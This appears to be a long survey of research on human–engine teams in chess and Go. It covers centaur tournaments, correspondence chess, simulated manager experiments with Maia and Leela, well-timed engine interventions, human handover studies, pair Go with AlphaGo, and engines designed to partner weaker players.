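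Nickel concludes that the centaurs did better overall in the eight tournaments, though the machines had some spectacular successes. The centaurs' advantage was larger when they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare.

Regan compared freestyle players with engines by their moves rather than their results. He used Stockfish 4 to analyse 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines alone from the same years, counting one player's games in one event or match segment as a performance. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked the performances by how often the player chose Stockfish's move, but slightly fewer than half when he ranked them by the average size of the player's errors.

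The human–engine teams often chose the move that a later, stronger engine would choose, but their errors were not clearly smaller overall than those of engines playing alone. Perhaps the teams made larger errors when they chose a different move. The comparison was somewhat unfair to them, because the engines with the smallest errors had two hours for their first 40 moves.

The most useful direct comparison comes from the 2014 tournament, in which each of the 30 invited players faced every other player once. Before each round, players could play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines playing alone. Nickel gives the results by engine.

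| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaurs' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 0.56 |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 0.56 |

An average of 0.56 corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points, but part of this lead came from playing White more often. The centaurs had White in 54 of the 96 games, and they scored 0.65 with White and only 0.44 with Black. Giving both colours equal weight reduces their average to 0.54, which is about one and a half standard errors above an even score, so luck could easily explain it.

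The engines also differed in their hardware and in the opening books their owners had given them. Against Cryptic, a private engine running on unusually powerful computers, the centaurs only broke even. The centaurs won 24 games against all the engines, 20 of them with White. Nickel takes this as a sign that their advantage lay mainly in the opening and almost disappeared if they gained nothing there. Any synergy was small by 2014, and a human with a good opening file could have supplied most of it before the game began.

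Anson Williams of England and his helpers won the Freestyle Battle 2014, according to The Week in Chess (*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). The organisers had hoped to hold a freestyle world championship. The following year they held a team cup with €24,000 in prizes, but this one was for engines, according to Steamhammer's *Final Report on Infinity Chess Team Cup 2015*.

In 2017 the same server invited centaurs and engines to compete for $20,000. After about 20 rounds, a participant called Ozymandias posted performance calculations in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread by Ozymandias and Steamhammer. Among players with a full set of games, two engines led with 11.5 points out of 20 and several centaurs followed with 11, a difference too small to be meaningful. Ozymandias had earlier calculated a draw rate of 89%. He also noted that the leading engine had played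 two much weaker opponents, the second of whom repeated the first one's losing line up to move 26.

These tables are also unreliable. Ozymandias found that the official records had confused centaurs with engines in several games, and he adjusted some results. But the tables no longer show centaurs ahead. In 2019, Wilkenfeld still wrote in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* that human–computer teams were better than any computer playing alone. He gave no results to support this, and the claim was probably out of date by then.

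### Chess skill stops predicting results

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested whether chess skill still helped when players used engines. They collected all official centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017 and found 112 participants who belonged to the international chess federation. They added these players' ordinary tournament games since 2000 so that they could compare the same people in ordinary, centaur and engine chess. In what they call engine games, the human selects and tunes the program and its opening database, but the program chooses the moves.

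| | Ordinary games | Centaur games | Engine games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of draws | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length in half-moves | 80 | 100 | 140 |

In ordinary games, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur games, the same difference had no detectable effect on winning and a small effect on losing. Krakowski and colleagues call the effect on losing negligible, which seems a little strong. By their own coefficients, the extra 183 points cut the odds of losing rather than drawing by about 15% in centaur games, compared with about 52% in ordinary games, so chess skill protected players from defeat much less in centaur games but perhaps still a little.

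The engine's rating didn't predict the results either, probably because the ratings varied too little, as with the amateurs in the endgame data. The players' engines had an average rating of 3155, and anyone could download a top program cheaply or for free. The result therefore doesn't show that a weak engine would have done just as well.

A player's earlier record with engines predicted results. Players who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game and 8.4 points less likely to lose an engine game. The measure was unrelated to ordinary chess skill in centaur chess, and there is weak evidence that the two were negatively related in engine chess.

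Krakowski and colleagues also looked for background information on the 20 winners and found it for 12. Ten of those 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and these ratings averaged 1994, about the level of a good club player.

This fits Kasparov's claim that process matters more than chess strength. But players with faster computers or better opening files would also score higher on a measure based on past results. The researchers partly addressed this by instead using the number of different engines a player had worked with, which was also associated with fewer losses in centaur games. Strong chess players had also been leaving centaur tournaments, where the average rating fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014. But the results were much the same when the researchers looked only at 2005 to 2008.

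The study compares humans with one another within each format, so it doesn't show whether a human–engine team beats an engine playing alone. Teams with skilled operators could do better than teams with less skilled ones even if an engine alone would do better than either.

### Days to think about every move

Freestyle players often ran out of time to check their ideas. Correspondence chess removes that problem, because players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, so human–engine teams now compete for its world championship.

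Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) compares his result with older ones. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, and Edwards himself had a margin of nine in an invitational tournament he finished in 1996. In his world final the margin was two, and one of those two wins came from a clerical error.

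Edwards credits two wins to human ideas beyond the engines' horizon, but both came from earlier tournaments. In one, against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, the position was known from an opening book whose author recommended castling. Engines also favoured castling because it leaves White a pawn up. But it leads to an ending in which the two sides' bishops move on squares of opposite colours, and Black can set up a blockade that White can't break. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a similar ending, with rooks in place of queens, that was winning.

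In the other, against Evgeny Lobanov in 2017, Edwards prepared a bishop move that seems to lose a piece. A few moves later White deliberately gives up a bishop, and it becomes clear only then that White is winning. Edwards calls the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". So an engine could confirm the idea once he had directed it to the right line, much as Stockfish could with the rook sacrifice in 2014.

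In his example from the world final, against Sergey Osipov, Edwards kept the pawns locked and shuffled his pieces for dozens of moves, hoping to make Black advance a queenside pawn step by step until the kingside attack became unstoppable. It took 37 moves to get the pawn to its second stop. Edwards believed he could force the next step too, but not before the fifty-move rule gave Black a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn on move 119. He thinks slow manoeuvres like this may be the main hope left for humans now that engines use neural networks.

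Two wins that the winner selected can show that human ideas once beat other human–engine teams, but not how often such ideas failed or whether an engine left running for a week would have found the same moves.

The next final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, gives the outcome as 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins followed from the sudden death of one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov. The ten opponents who received those wins shared the title.

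With 17 players there were 136 games. The 16 players other than Dronov drew all 120 games among themselves, so only their results against him separated them. Dronov must also have drawn his remaining six games, which left those six opponents half a point behind the champions.

The next final, the 34th, began in December 2024 with 15 participants because the organisers couldn't find 17 qualified players who wanted to take part. If it lasts as long as the previous one, it will finish in the autumn of 2027. The 35th was due to start in late 2026, but Tani proposed postponing it to the middle of 2027 because of the same shortage of players. Entries to the federation's tournaments for earning titles still rose by 6% in 2024, so correspondence chess as a whole wasn't dying.

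### Has the human become a liability?

The independent writer Gwern Branwen has argued that the centaur era lasted barely a decade and that the human then became a net liability. On this view, a person who overrules a far stronger engine will nearly always replace a better move with a worse one. Ciancarini and Pareschi call this an "asymmetric error channel", in which the human has few chances left to improve the engine's choice and many to spoil it. They add that people may still be useful in setting goals or selecting the tools.

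A human–engine team that always plays the engine's move is exactly as strong as the engine, so the team can be weaker than the engine only if the human overrides the engine's choice.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different things. The reply is about what a sensible centaur could achieve, and Gwern's claim is about what real ones do. Suppose that an override gains g when it is right and costs l when it is wrong, and that it is right with probability r. Overriding pays only if

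r × g > (1 − r) × l

r > l / (g + l)

If a wrong override loses four times as much as a right one gains, the human must be right more than 80% of the time for overriding to help on average. As engines improve, a smaller share of overrides are right, so a human who keeps overriding at the old rate does more and more harm. A human who notices this will stop overriding, and the team will then play the same moves as the engine alone.

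A human who only copies the engine's moves is also at a slight disadvantage to an engine playing alone. Nickel points out that an engine on its own uses the opponent's thinking time to prepare its reply and can then answer at once, while a centaur loses time operating the program. Humans also enter wrong moves. An engine connected directly to the server wouldn't make the clerical error that gave Edwards one of his two wins. When Ozymandias calculated the 2017 performances, he set aside many blunders because most of them were slips of the mouse. That makes sense for measuring how well the players analysed, but those slips should count when judging whether a human operator is a liability.

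#### Why all those draws don't settle it

The 33rd final does not prove that the human adds nothing. If both sides play well enough to hold a draw, the score is 0.5 whether the human improves the engine's moves, copies them, or makes them slightly worse. Small inaccuracies in chess generally do not turn a drawn position into a lost one.

If an engine alone would lose one game in 1,000 at this speed and a centaur one in 10,000, the centaur would be ten times as reliable, but a 120-game tournament would usually show no difference. The engine would have an 89% chance of losing no games, and the centaur a 99% chance. The tournament would also usually show no difference if the two rates were reversed, so that adding the human made the team ten times as likely to lose.

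The final limits how much the finalists could have differed. If even one game in 40 had a winner, 120 draws in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. But every finalist was a human with an engine, so the final gives no value for P(A), the performance of an engine alone, in the synergy formula.

A better test would start from positions close to the border between a draw and a win, where a small improvement can change the result. Centaurs and unaided engines would have the same hardware, time and opening files, and would play each position from both sides. The 2014 games come closest, but a common time limit was the only one of these controls they had.

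#### Programs that choose between engines

The economist Tyler Cowen promoted centaurs in his book *Average Is Over*. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (February 2024), he writes that the human's job was usually to decide which program to follow when the programs disagreed, not to add chess judgement. For years the engines were so strong that this no longer made sense. Engines that work on quite different principles, such as Stockfish and AlphaZero, then made the choice interesting again, but now a program makes it.

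His example is a system by Tom Zahavy and colleagues that combines up to ten players based on AlphaZero, each with a different strategy. If one gets stuck, the system switches to another. It played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzle positions that the mathematician Roger Penrose had designed to confuse computers.

This is evidence that a single very strong engine still leaves room for improvement, which weakens the claim that a partner had nothing left to add. But it also raises the standard a human has to meet. If a program can do the choosing, the stronger member in the synergy formula is the whole automatic team. A human who picks well between two engines may beat each of them and still lose to a program that picks among ten. Cowen doesn't cite a direct contest between a human chooser and an automatic one, so his example doesn't show how large the difference would be.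 Shoresh and Loewenstein have since used simulated teams to study the related problem of choosing which moves a weaker player should decide.

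## Simulated teams: choosing the moves at which the weaker player decides

When the human and the engine in a centaur team disagree, someone has to decide whose move to play. Tournament records can't show how well a team chose, because nobody played out the rejected moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, therefore simulated the whole team, so that they could change only the rule for choosing. Maia stood in for the human, and Leela was the engine.

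### Two players and a manager

The Maia network in this experiment plays roughly like a person rated 1900. Neither Maia nor Leela searched ahead, so each proposed the move its network ranked highest. When the two proposals matched, the team played that move. When they differed, a third program, the manager, picked one of them, so the team could never play a move that neither Maia nor Leela had proposed.

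In the first experiment, Shoresh and Loewenstein chose a Leela network about as weak as Maia. The opponent was Stockfish 11 at a search depth of 1. Each team played 1,000 games, once as White and once as Black from each of 500 opening positions. The Elo differences below are calculated from the scores with the usual formula.

| Player or manager | Average score | Elo difference from Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
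| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Expert manager, search depth 1 | 0.4775 | +55 |
| Expert manager at its best | 0.501 | +71 |
| Manager trained by reinforcement learning | 0.5435 | +101 |
| Oracle | 0.799 | +311 |

A manager that flipped a coin scored between Maia and Leela. So mixing two different players neither helped nor hurt by itself, and the synergy in the other rows came from choosing well which player decided each move.

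### Why the expert chooses badly

The expert manager, Stockfish 14, rated both proposed moves and picked the one it rated higher. At a search depth of 15, it would have scored 0.942 if it had played the games itself. With Stockfish as manager, the team scored 0.4775 at depth 1 and never more than 0.501 at any of the four depths that Shoresh and Loewenstein tried, so making the manager much stronger at chess raised the team's score by only about 0.02.

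The trouble is in what the expert's ratings mean. Let Q(s, a) be the expected score after move a in position s. The expert compares

Q_expert(s, Maia's move) with Q_expert(s, Leela's move)

where Q_expert assumes that the expert itself will play on. But Maia and Leela will play on, so the comparison that matters is

Q_team(s, Maia's move) with Q_team(s, Leela's move)

In the worked example, the expert would choose position A over position B and leave the six forced moves to Maia and Leela. Shoresh and Loewenstein compare this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty experts have in imagining what others don't know.

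The expert's ratings are still useful, because a move that loses the queen for nothing is bad no matter who plays the rest of the game. Even a shallow search catches many such moves, which is probably why the depth-1 expert achieved most of the gain. A deeper search mainly adds advantages that only a strong player could use.

Shoresh and Loewenstein trained the other manager without this assumption. Whenever the two players disagreed in a training game, the researchers played the game to the end from each move, with the current version of the manager making all later choices. They trained the next version on which move had turned out better for this team, then repeated the process. This manager chose a player from the position alone, yet it outscored an expert that was given both moves.

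Comparing the trained manager with the expert isn't a clean test of the expert's false assumption, because only the manager had practised with the same partners against the same opponent. Some of its lead may come from having learned the habits of that opponent, a shallow Stockfish 11, and that part would disappear against any other opponent.

### What the trained manager learned

To see whether the manager had found a rule that a person could apply, Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions where it chose Maia with those where it chose Leela. The Maia positions came later in the game on average, after 50 half-moves rather than 39. The team was also further ahead in them, leading by 5.5 points rather than 1.0 under the traditional point values for pieces.

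None of these differences was large enough to separate the two groups of positions well. A simple weighted sum of 15 such features chose the same player every time. A deep neural network given the same 15 features and trained to imitate the trained manager scored 0.47. So the features contain useful information, but only in combinations too complicated to teach to people.

The manager learned some chess without being given the rules. Shoresh and Loewenstein measured how much weight its network gave to each square, and it gave more to pieces than to empty squares and more to attacked pieces than to safe ones. It gave no extra weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's preferred moves, so it probably wasn't predicting the moves and judging them. Such weights are an imperfect guide to what a network computes, but the result is some evidence against the idea from the centaur tournaments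 that chess skill no longer matters. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that a human manager who knew no chess would fail to produce synergy.

### A manager that can see how the game ends

The oracle's 0.799 suggests that even the trained manager missed most of what the team could have achieved. At each disagreement, the oracle simulates play after both moves, with the stronger team member making all the team's later moves against the real opponent program. It then picks the move that led to the better result.

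In one respect this underestimates what perfect choices could achieve, because the oracle tries only one continuation per move. A full search through all later choices would do at least as well. No manager could use either method in a real game, because both require knowing the opponent's replies in advance.

This can be a large advantage even when neither move is better. Suppose the team wins with probability 0.4 after either move and otherwise loses. A manager that must choose before the game continues scores 0.4 on average, whichever move it picks. The oracle sees both results before choosing. If the results are independent and the opponent then replies as it did in the simulation, the oracle loses only when both continuations lose, so it scores 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 on average. It gets another such chance at the next disagreement.

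In this example the oracle gains 0.24 even though neither player contributes a better move. The gap between 0.5435 and 0.799 therefore reflects both better judgement about the two players and advance knowledge of one opponent's replies, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### When the engine is much stronger

The gap in strength between partners is far wider in a real centaur than in this team. Shoresh and Loewenstein therefore kept the same Maia and replaced Leela's network with three successively stronger ones. They also strengthened the opponent, using Stockfish 14 at search depths of 4, 7 and 10, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. To show synergy, a team had to score higher than Leela alone.

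With the first of the stronger networks, the trained manager and a depth-15 expert still produced synergy. The expert did better this time, perhaps because its assumption about who plays the rest of the game is less wrong when the team contains a stronger player. With the two strongest networks, neither manager produced synergy. All the managers did worse as the gap in strength grew, but the oracle still scored considerably more than Leela alone.

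The oracle rarely chose the weaker player. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that a small number of decisions account for most of what Maia can contribute, which would make those decisions hard to find. For example, if Maia has the better move in 50 of 1,000 disagreements, and a manager picks the better move 90% of the time whichever player proposes it, the manager will choose Maia correctly 45 times and wrongly 95 times (10% of 950). Only about a third of its choices of Maia are correct. In an even team, where Maia has the better move 500 times, 90% of those choices would be correct. The manager is equally accurate in both teams, but in the first team its choices of Maia do more harm than good unless a correct one gains more than twice what a wrong one loses.

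The oracle's results are weaker evidence than Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that a 1900-rated player has a lot to offer even a much stronger engine. An oracle can benefit from a slightly inferior move by Maia if this particular opponent answers it badly, so some of the remaining synergy must come from foresight about the opponent. The experiment does establish that two sensible ways of choosing, one with great chess strength and the other with special training, both stopped working as the gap in strength grew.

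### One strong move in a weak player's game

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) tests the reverse arrangement, in which a weak player makes nearly all the moves and a strong engine steps in once or twice. Both opponents were versions of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500. The helper, which assisted only White, was Stockfish at 3190. Each average comes from a million games, again with no human players.

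| Help for White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random time | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random times | 0.585 |
| One move, fixed threshold | 0.656 |
| One move, compared with waiting | 0.705 |
| Two moves, compared with waiting | 0.822 |

A single strong move at a random moment did not improve the score. In most positions the weak player would have found a decent move anyway, or would soon have wasted the advantage. The measured score actually fell slightly, but a second random move raised it by 0.021 and a third by 0.020, so a real loss from the first would be odd. A small difference between the test runs is a more likely explanation.

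The same move at a well-chosen moment added 0.19, far more than five random ones. Under the simpler rule that Keren tested, the helper generates ten moves that the weak player might make and ten of its own before each of White's moves. It steps in if the positions after its own moves are better on average by at least 0.205.

To get those values, Keren refitted Stockfish's evaluations for each move number to the actual results of games between the weak players. This gave substantially better results than using Stockfish's evaluations directly. In terms of the handover loss, the refitting replaces E(s) with an estimate of H(s) for the weak player, the correction that the expert manager lacked.

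#### Use the move now or save it

Keren's better rule also takes account of later opportunities. Let U be the gain in the final result if the helper plays this move and the weak player plays all the rest. Let W be the gain to expect from saving the intervention for a better moment. The helper steps in when

U ≥ W + θ

where θ is a small margin that Keren tuned by trial. A program trained on 100,000 stored games estimates W from the course of the game so far.

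Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. A simplified case shows why timing is worth so much. Suppose that at each move the helper could add 0.30 with probability 0.1, and otherwise only 0.05. An intervention at a random move adds 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075 on average. If there are two moves left and the first offers only 0.05, the helper should wait, because the last move is worth 0.075 on average. Working backwards in this way, the value of having one intervention and n moves left is

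V(n) = 0.30 − 0.225 × 0.9^(n−1)

With 30 moves left, this is 0.289, nearly four times as much as at a random moment. The helper waits for a big opportunity, and one occurs in about 96% of such games.

A helper with more interventions can accept smaller gains from each. Keren's threshold rule for two interventions required a gain of only 0.141 for the first and 0.199 for the second. The score rose to 0.838 with three interventions and 0.907 with four.

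Keren also tried a version with hindsight, in which the helper plays out two games, one where it steps in now and one where it waits for the next signal, and counts the better result. This version scored 0.743 with one intervention. Keren takes the improvement as a sign that better timing is possible, but the better of two results is higher on average than a single result even when both choices are equally good, which is a smaller form of the oracle's advantage.

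#### Would people do as well?

Keren checked how well human players rated 1500 to 1520 on Lichess convert an advantage. When White had a calibrated expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the weakened engine averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64. At move 15 the figures were 0.67 and 0.58. Across all the cases examined, humans scored about 0.08 less, so Keren subtracts 0.08 from the 0.71 for one well-timed move and gets 0.63 as a cautious estimate for people.

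That estimate is rough. The difference was larger for bigger advantages, which are the ones a good intervention creates. A 1500 rating in Stockfish's settings may not match 1500 on Lichess, and weakened engines make different mistakes from people. But the drop comes from real games, and it suggests that a simulation with weak engines will understate the handover loss for humans.

### Trying it with people

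Few experiments of this kind have involved people. Ciancarini and Pareschi surveyed 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that evaluated human–AI synergy. Two other experiments measured how people continue after a strong move.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing a single move for a weaker player. The first used Stockfish's best move. The second used the move after which a network trained on 256 million positions from Lichess games predicted that a player of that rating would score best. In simulations from random positions, the second method was better at every rating, by over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for those rated 2400.

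In a small handover experiment, 20 players recruited from local chess clubs played 600 games. Each game began just after either a move chosen for humans or Stockfish's move, and the human played on alone, at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move, against a program imitating a player of similar strength. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move chosen for humans, by more than 35 percentage points in the lowest-rated group. There was no difference among the seven players rated between 2000 and 2400.

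Narayanan and colleagues picked positions where their model predicted a gap of at least 20 points, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary positions. The predicted gap was also too low for the weakest players and much too high for the strongest. But the study shows with real people that the best move for an engine can be a bad one for the person who has to continue.

The benefit of choosing moves for humans also depends on how often the engine intervenes. In simulated games with repeated interventions, these moves remained better than Stockfish's for 800-rated players even when the engine played as many as half the moves, but for 2400-rated players only when it played up to about 5%. Stockfish's assumption that a strong player will continue the game becomes more accurate as the engine plays more of the moves.

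People may also play worse after receiving a move because they haven't done the thinking behind it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players, 36 of them titled. In some games a program showed them the best move at critical moments, and in others it only alerted them that the moment was critical. When players saw the move, they chose better at that moment but then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. The alert alone helped less at the critical moment but also improved the later moves. Overall, players did better with either kind of help than with none.

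The researchers attribute the later mistakes to an interruption in the players' own thinking, and one participant admitted to becoming lazy. The mistakes may also have happened because the engine's moves led to positions that were harder for a human. Giving the same positions to players who had not seen any advice could distinguish between these causes.

The alert alone gave stronger players over 70% of the benefit of seeing the move. This is encouraging for handovers because the player only needs to know that a decision matters, and then does the thinking that the next few moves will require.

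### Deciding when a human should take over

Keren's helper has a much easier job than a manager who must decide when a human should overrule a superhuman engine. The helper is far stronger than the player it assists, so it can foresee that player's mistakes. The manager would have to foresee the engine's mistakes, and usually no player stronger than the engine is available to ask. Shoresh and Loewenstein's most uneven teams did have such a player, since the depth-15 expert searched deeper than the opponent that Leela could only match, but the expert's choices still produced no synergy.

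A trained manager doesn't need a stronger player, but it needs a record of the results of many games after each choice. Shoresh and Loewenstein could generate that record easily because both partners were programs. A human partner would have to play thousands of games with the same engine, and would improve or tire along the way.

When the human has to take over for good, the handover loss matters far more than the engine's mistakes, and somebody with a good model of the human can estimate it. If the handover can happen at any point in the next twenty moves, the engine can wait for a position where the loss is small, just as Keren's helper waits for a large gain. Neither experiment tested this. Keren's results suggest that it could work against an opponent of the human's own strength, since a weak player who got two good moves and played the rest alone still scored 0.822. The odds games give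 less reason to expect it to work against a much stronger opponent.

The handover to the human can wait for a suitable position only if somebody controls when it happens. If the engine may fail without warning, it has to keep the position playable for the human at every move, as it must when a coin flip decides who moves next.

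## Sharing control move by move: pair Go and engines built for weaker partners

In pair Go, two teams of two share a board, and partners take turns placing their team's stones. On 26 May 2017, at a Go summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, the professionals Gu Li and Lian Xiao played a pair Go game against each other, each with a copy of AlphaGo as his partner. Gu's team had Black and Lian's had White. Control of each team passed between human and engine after each of its moves, so both partners had to continue from the other's play.

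### Four players at one board

DeepMind (2017) announced pair Go as one of several formats for exploring the game with AlphaGo. The players moved in a fixed order: Gu, Lian, Gu's AlphaGo, Lian's AlphaGo. The rules barred partners from discussing their plans, and this soon caused trouble, according to CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017). After about 30 stones, both professionals began hesitating for long periods because both copies of AlphaGo were playing moves that went against Go tradition. The commentators couldn't explain the moves either. Lian used up his hour of thinking time and had to play every later move within a minute. He then found a weak spot in Black's position on the left side, and his team won after a fierce fight.

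The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), adapted from DeepMind's own report, gives a more harmonious account, in which the partners agreed with each other's moves but sometimes surprised each other. Both accounts can be true, because a player can approve of a partner's move without knowing what to do next. In an interview afterwards, Lian said he had wanted to understand how AlphaGo thought, but had perhaps kept playing his own ideas and dragged AlphaGo towards them.

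Late in the game, Gu's AlphaGo suggested resigning. Gu refused, and agreed only when it repeated the suggestion some moves later, according to *The Future of Go Summit*. He had good reason to play on, because AlphaGo had learned to judge positions largely from games against itself, while in this game a human short of time would make half of White's remaining moves.

The game lasted 220 moves, 55 for each player, which is far too few to measure how well professionals continue from AlphaGo's moves. The result doesn't help either, because both teams had the same engine. Someone could still use a modern Go engine to find the mistakes in the 110 human moves and compare them with those in the two professionals' ordinary games at a similar speed. Even then, the two humans had different tasks, because Gu always moved straight after the opposing AlphaGo and Lian straight after Gu. In chess, at least,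 this difference can matter a great deal if the engine sets traps.

### Two ways to share a chess game

Hamade and colleagues ran an experiment with thousands of games shared in this way. They wanted a very strong engine that a much weaker player could take over from at any moment and still do well. They compare this to a self-driving car that must be ready to hand control back to the driver at short notice.

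In Hamade and colleagues' experiment, two teams play chess, each with a strong senior and a weak junior. Both juniors are copies of Maia 1100, the version for players at roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess. One senior is always Leela, and the other is the engine they want to test. They limited Leela's search to 1,500 positions per move to save time and estimate that it still plays at a rating of about 3050.

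In the first format, the coin flip, a fair coin decides before each move whether the senior or the junior makes it, and the two can't consult. Some sequences of flips favour White or Black, so the researchers used every sequence twice, with the teams swapping colours.

The other format, hand and brain, is popular with human players too. The senior is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The junior is the hand and chooses which piece of that type to move and where. Maia draws its move at random from the probabilities it predicts, so the brain can't know exactly which move it will play. According to Hamade and colleagues, Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain for a weaker partner, he often picks a worse move because it suits the partner better.

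In both formats, a score of 50% means that the tested engine is exactly as good a senior as Leela.

### Three engines that expect a weak partner

Each of the three new engines uses a different method to take the junior into account.

The tree agent is Maia with a search added. It looks ahead through possible continuations, using only Maia, not a strong engine, to predict the moves and estimate who will win. It therefore picks moves that turn out well if players rated 1100 play the rest of the game.

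The expector looks two half-moves ahead, at the opponents' reply and its own team's next move. The coin may give either of these to a senior (S) or a junior (J), so there are four equally likely cases. The expector simulates all four for each of five candidate moves, gets the probability of winning, w, from Leela, and takes the average:

value of a move = (w_SS + w_SJ + w_JS + w_JJ) / 4

The first letter stands for whoever replies for the opponents, and the second for whoever moves next for the expector's team. An invented example shows what this rule does, with winning probabilities in percent.

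| Opponents' reply | Own team's next move | Leela's move | Simple move | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | Senior | 60 | 57 | 52 |
| Senior | Junior | 48 | 56 | 46 |
| Junior | Senior | 66 | 62 | 84 |
| Junior | Junior | 54 | 61 | 78 |
| Average | | 57 | 59 | 65 |

Leela chooses moves on the assumption that everyone plays well, so it uses only the top row and picks the move worth 60. The expector picks the trap because the opposing junior will probably fall into it. If the opponents had no junior, only the top two rows would count. The averages would then be 54, 56.5 and 49, and the expector would pick the simple move, which is the easiest for its partner to continue from. So the same rule can lead an engine to help its partner or to set traps, depending on the opponents.

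In hand and brain, the expector considers each type of piece and averages over the moves that Maia might make with it.

The attuned agent is a retrained Leela. Hamade and colleagues generated 10,000 games between two teams of Leela and Maia, then continued training Leela on them so that it could learn how games end when Maia is involved. Generating the games took about ten hours, and the training took about three. They trained eight versions to check that the result wasn't luck, and these scored between 53.5% and 56%.

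### Better partners and worse players

Hamade and colleagues tested all three engines, and also Maia itself as the senior. The last column gives each engine's score against Leela in ordinary chess, without partners.

| Senior | Coin flip | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
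| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

The ordinary games used the coin-flip versions of the expector and the attuned agent. By the usual formula, the expector is about 315 Elo points weaker than Leela when it plays alone, but the team it leads is about 120 points stronger than Leela's. The contrast is even greater for the tree agent, which loses practically every ordinary game against Leela but is still a better partner than Leela.

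This can't be only because a weaker senior plays more like its junior. When Maia was the senior, it resembled the junior as closely as possible, but its team lost badly. A good partner for Maia still has to contribute something Maia lacks.

Hand and brain is a second example of this. Maia scored 40% against the team of Leela and Maia when it chose its own moves without a brain, and 27.5% when another Maia served as its brain. Narrowing a player's choices seems to do harm unless whoever narrows them is stronger than the player.

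One variant of the attuned agent shows the trade-off between strength and compatibility. The standard version learned from the moves of both Leela and Maia. When the researchers trained a version only on Leela's moves, it was much stronger in ordinary chess, scoring 36.5% against Leela, but its coin-flip score fell from 55% to 52%. The researchers suspect that learning Maia's moves made the standard version search the continuations Maia would play.

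#### Where the points came from

Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each player's moves cost. The loss of a move is the drop in the team's probability of winning, in percentage points, according to Leela. In the expector's coin-flip games, the average losses per move were:

| | Expector's team | Leela's team |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Junior (Maia 1100) | 3.37 | 4.21 |

The expector lost 0.21 more points per move than Leela. But its junior lost 0.84 fewer points per move than Leela's junior, although the two juniors were identical programs. The expector's team therefore gained 0.63 points for every two moves, one by each partner. In a game of 50 moves per side, each partner makes about 25, so the total gain is roughly 25 × 0.63, or 16 points. This is close to the team's actual winning margin of 16.5 points.

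For all three engines, the gap between the juniors widened as their teams got closer to winning. Hamade and colleagues explain that a junior's mistakes can throw away a winning position but make little difference in a losing one. An engine that plans for a handover should therefore be most careful when its team is ahead, which is when a normal engine has the least reason to avoid complicated positions.

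### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

The difference of 0.84 may have arisen because the expector left its own junior with easy positions, which would be useful in any handover, or because it left the opposing junior with hard ones, which is useful only if the other side has a weak player.

Hamade and colleagues used the random order of moves to separate the two. They say a senior tricks the opposing junior if that junior makes larger errors right after the senior's move than right after its junior partner's move. A senior helps its own junior if the junior makes smaller errors when the senior, rather than the junior, made the team's previous move. An opponent always replies in between, so there are two helping effects, one for replies by the opposing senior and one for replies by the opposing junior. They also measured an indirect effect by comparing the two juniors' errors when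 neither senior had made either of the last two half-moves. This tests whether a senior steers the whole game towards positions that suit its junior.

The table gives each new engine's effect in percentage points of winning probability, with Leela's effect in the same games in brackets. Positive numbers are good for the engine's team.

| Effect | Tree agent | Expector | Attuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
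| Tricking | 0.54 (−0.03) | 1.38 (−0.27) | 0.25 (−0.01) |
| Helping, opposing senior replies in between | 0.46 (0.15) | 1.88 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.20) |
| Helping, opposing junior replies in between | 0.36 (0.26) | 0.61 (0.30) | 0.21 (0.34) |
| Indirect, compared with Leela | 0.56 | −0.18 | 0.37 |

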